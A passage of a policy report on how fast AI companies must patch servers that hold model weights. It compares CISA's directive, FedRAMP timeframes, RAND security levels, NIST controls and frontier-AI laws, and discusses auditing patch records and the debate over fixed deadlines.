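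Missing data can also lengthen the deadline. VulnCheck notes that when CISA hasn't published whether an attack can be automated and what impact it would have, agencies have to judge this themselves. If a flaw on an exposed machine gives total control and nobody has reported an attack, an agency that wrongly decides the attack can't be automated will have a deadline of 14 days instead of 3.

The directive is vague about what the check for intruders involves. In *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), IANS expects it to mean searching logs and other records for known signs of intrusion. Such a search could easily miss a spy who uses new tools. The directive also requires the check only for flaws already in KEV.

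Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. CISA was already setting very short deadlines for some exploited flaws. In August, it allowed three days to fix the Linux container escape CVE-2026-53362. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on 27 October that agencies had until 29 October to fix exploited flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on.

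The directive binds civilian executive branch agencies. It doesn't apply directly to contractors, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems. An AI company could therefore take on the deadlines by signing a government contract. The deadlines are advisory for everyone else, and Inside Privacy quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, as strongly encouraging "all partners to adopt similar actions".

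### Deadlines for certified cloud services

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, changed its own rules to match. FedRAMP (2026) judged that monthly scans, which most of its older certifications rely on, are insufficient. It brought its new rules forward by almost six months, to 7 December 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan, with notice to every agency, until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

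Any company that wants to keep a FedRAMP certificate must follow these rules, but only for the certified service. An AI company that sells a certified version of its model to agencies would have to follow them on the servers behind that version, but probably not on a separate training cluster.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets different timeframes for four classes of certification. For flaws with the greatest potential impact on agencies they are:

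| Class | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| C | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| D | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |

For flaws with less impact, the timeframes extend to as much as 192 days.

The 12-hour period starts when the provider has evaluated the flaw, not when the patch comes out. The provider can meet the deadline by reducing the flaw's impact to a lower rating, without installing the patch. If each new rating starts a new period, a Class D provider could lower the worst kind of flaw one rating at a time and take almost five weeks before the timeframes stopped applying. It could then leave what remained to routine maintenance.

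FedRAMP's rules are firmer about known exploited flaws, which providers should remove by CISA's deadline even if they have already blocked every known way to exploit them. FedRAMP uses "should" for both these and other flaws, and explains that for exploited flaws the word allows exceptions for valid technical reasons.

FedRAMP's impact rating measures harm to government agencies, so it is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. A thief who copied a model without affecting the agencies' data or service might do them little direct harm. A provider that rated only that harm could give itself months to fix a flaw that exposes the weights.

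The rules differ widely for the invented kernel flaw from the comparison of ranking tools, which has a severity of 8.5 and gives root on an internal weight host:

| Rule | While no attacks are known | After CISA lists the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | 21 days | 21 days |
| RAND, SL3 | 21 days, or 7 if the company calls it critical | The same |
| CISA | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| FedRAMP, Class D | 1 to 96 days, depending on impact | CISA's date |

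RAND's deadlines don't shorten when attacks begin, and CISA's don't depend on what the machine holds. An AI company could combine them by setting RAND's seven-day deadline on every weight host for any flaw that exposes the weights, and shortening it to three days or less once anyone reports an attack.

### NIST leaves the number blank

FedRAMP and the SL5 draft both draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many of its controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, including the number of days allowed for installing security updates.

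In August 2025 NIST revised its catalogue of security controls to help organisations manage the risks of patches. New controls cover finding out why an update failed and acting on the answer, designing systems to keep their critical functions running during an attack, and using a set format for security logs. Victoria Pillitteri, who led the revision, also stressed monitoring how an updated component affects the rest of the system.

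According to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, the revision didn't change the baselines, which are the sets of controls that NIST recommends for systems of low, moderate and high sensitivity. An organisation that follows a baseline therefore isn't automatically required to adopt the new controls.

### Laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, differs from CISA's approach by requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. A developer that wrote a seven-day patching deadline into its framework would be legally required to meet it, which may make it reluctant to publish a number.

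The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which was later amended, required large developers to have a written protocol with "reasonable" protections against unauthorised access. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The version published in July 2025 lists regular software updates and patch management among its security measures.

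Words such as "reasonable" and "regular" have some advantages in a law, because a deadline chosen in 2025 could already be too slow. But a regulator then has to argue afterward, perhaps following a theft, about what was reasonable. Published deadlines from RAND or CISA could help, since a company that took two months to fix an exploited flaw would have to explain why it took that long when federal agencies had to fix it in days.

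### What AI companies have disclosed

Meta has not disclosed the time limit for its maintenance trains, and OpenAI had not finished rolling out a protective setting before the TanStack attack. Neither fact shows how quickly either company patches the systems that host its model weights.

A useful disclosure would give the deadline, the machines it applies to and the event from which it is counted. It would also report how many weight hosts needed each patch, how many received it in time, how late the last one was, and how many had an exemption. The company could publish these figures after fixing the flaw, to avoid guiding attackers to machines that were still vulnerable.

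An audit finding that a company follows its patching policy is much less informative to readers who can't see the policy, because a company that allows itself 90 days to apply patches can pass the audit every year.

### Checking a deadline from outside

Companies that scan the internet can estimate how quickly an organisation patches its public servers, but they can't see internal servers that hold model weights. An outside auditor therefore needs the organisation's patching records and a way to check that they are accurate.

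Inspecting a sample of machines is a weak test of whether all of them are patched. If one of 2,000 weight hosts has missed a patch, an auditor who inspects 100 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and would need to inspect 1,900 for a 95 per cent chance. The auditor would do better to check the complete record of installation dates and use a sample to test the record's accuracy. FedRAMP lets providers scan a sample of effectively identical machines, but a machine that has missed an update no longer matches the others.

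The inventory needs a separate test, because a forgotten server doesn't appear in any patching record. An auditor could compare the inventory with purchase records or with the devices that the company's network switches detect.

Hardware can supply some of the evidence. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that record which firmware they started with and sign the record using a key built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can then verify the firmware without trusting the server. Thiergart and colleagues intend this mainly for people who are about to send the accelerator sensitive data, but an auditor could use similar dated records to see when an update took effect. The method works only for machines that the auditor knows about. It also identifies a version without showing that the version fixes the flaw, so NVIDIA's incomplete container patch would have passed such a check.

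RAND's rule on denying access makes an auditor's work easier. If a machine that misses a patching deadline automatically loses access to the weights, the auditor can request a list of the machines with access on any day and check whether any are out of date, without reconstructing months of history. If a server already stores weights, the company also has to shut it down or remove the files, because disconnecting it leaves a copy on the disk.

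How often a company checks its systems also matters. Under FedRAMP's older route, Class D providers must verify the status of their machines at least once a month, although their shortest timeframe is 12 hours. FedRAMP also recommends scanning a sample daily, which would narrow this gap. Providers must treat a failure of their scanning process as a vulnerability, so they can't count a failed scan as a clean result.

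### The dispute over fixed deadlines

IANS, a security advisory firm, says CISA's deadlines are "unusually aggressive" and shorter than those of most mature enterprises. The deadlines count calendar days, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday evening ends on Monday evening. Patching over a weekend is seriously difficult for a small agency, but less so for a frontier AI company, which should have qualified security staff on call at all hours under RAND's SL2.

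The objection about testing is harder to answer. The ordinary staged release outlined earlier takes 13 days plus review, which fits comfortably within SL2's 21-day deadline but exceeds SL3's seven days. To meet SL3's deadline without cutting tests, the company would have to finish the wider rollout in about four days instead of ten.

Staff may also treat a deadline as a target, planning to finish on the seventh day of a seven-day window even when the patch was ready on the second. FedRAMP tries to prevent this by reminding providers that its timeframes are maximums and that providers should act much faster. A company could report how long it typically takes to install a patch, alongside the share installed on time.

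People who can't change a deadline may also argue for a category with a later one. Classifying a machine as internal or an attack as hard to automate can add weeks to the deadline under CISA's table. FedRAMP limits this by telling providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the provider has evidence otherwise. An AI company could similarly treat a machine as a weight host whenever its connection to the weights is uncertain.

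One argument for fixed deadlines is that people outside the company bear some of the risk. RAND points out that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company. A company weighs the cost of an outage against its own losses from theft, but a stolen model could harm people who had no say in the decision. If the company alone decides how long to delay each patch, it will tend to delay longer than those people would accept.

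Fixed deadlines also mean that an engineer who wants to stop a training run to install a patch doesn't have to persuade the team that owns the run, because the company set the deadline in advance. Exceptions are still possible, but someone has to request and sign each one.

The case for a fixed maximum patching time seems stronger than the case against it for weight hosts, because one unpatched machine can be enough for a thief. Rather than dropping the deadline, a better response to the objections is to allow documented exceptions for patches that fail their tests, each with a temporary protection and an expiry date.

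### Do mandates make organisations faster?

Ordinary patching statistics can't show how much a deadline speeds up patching. Most of the organisations in Moody's data had no legal duty to fix exploited flaws sooner than other flaws, but they still did. If federal agencies also fix KEV flaws sooner, some of the difference may come from knowing about the attacks and some from the deadline.

Penalties probably matter as well. CISA's earlier directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A cloud provider that ignores FedRAMP's new rules can lose its certificate and, as a result, its federal customers.

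The changes in December 2026 offer a better test. Many cloud providers run a certified service for the government alongside an ordinary commercial one, often with the same engineers and much of the same software. If patching speeds up after 7 December on the certified service but not on the commercial one, the new rules are the most likely reason. An AI company with both kinds of service could compare them using its own records.
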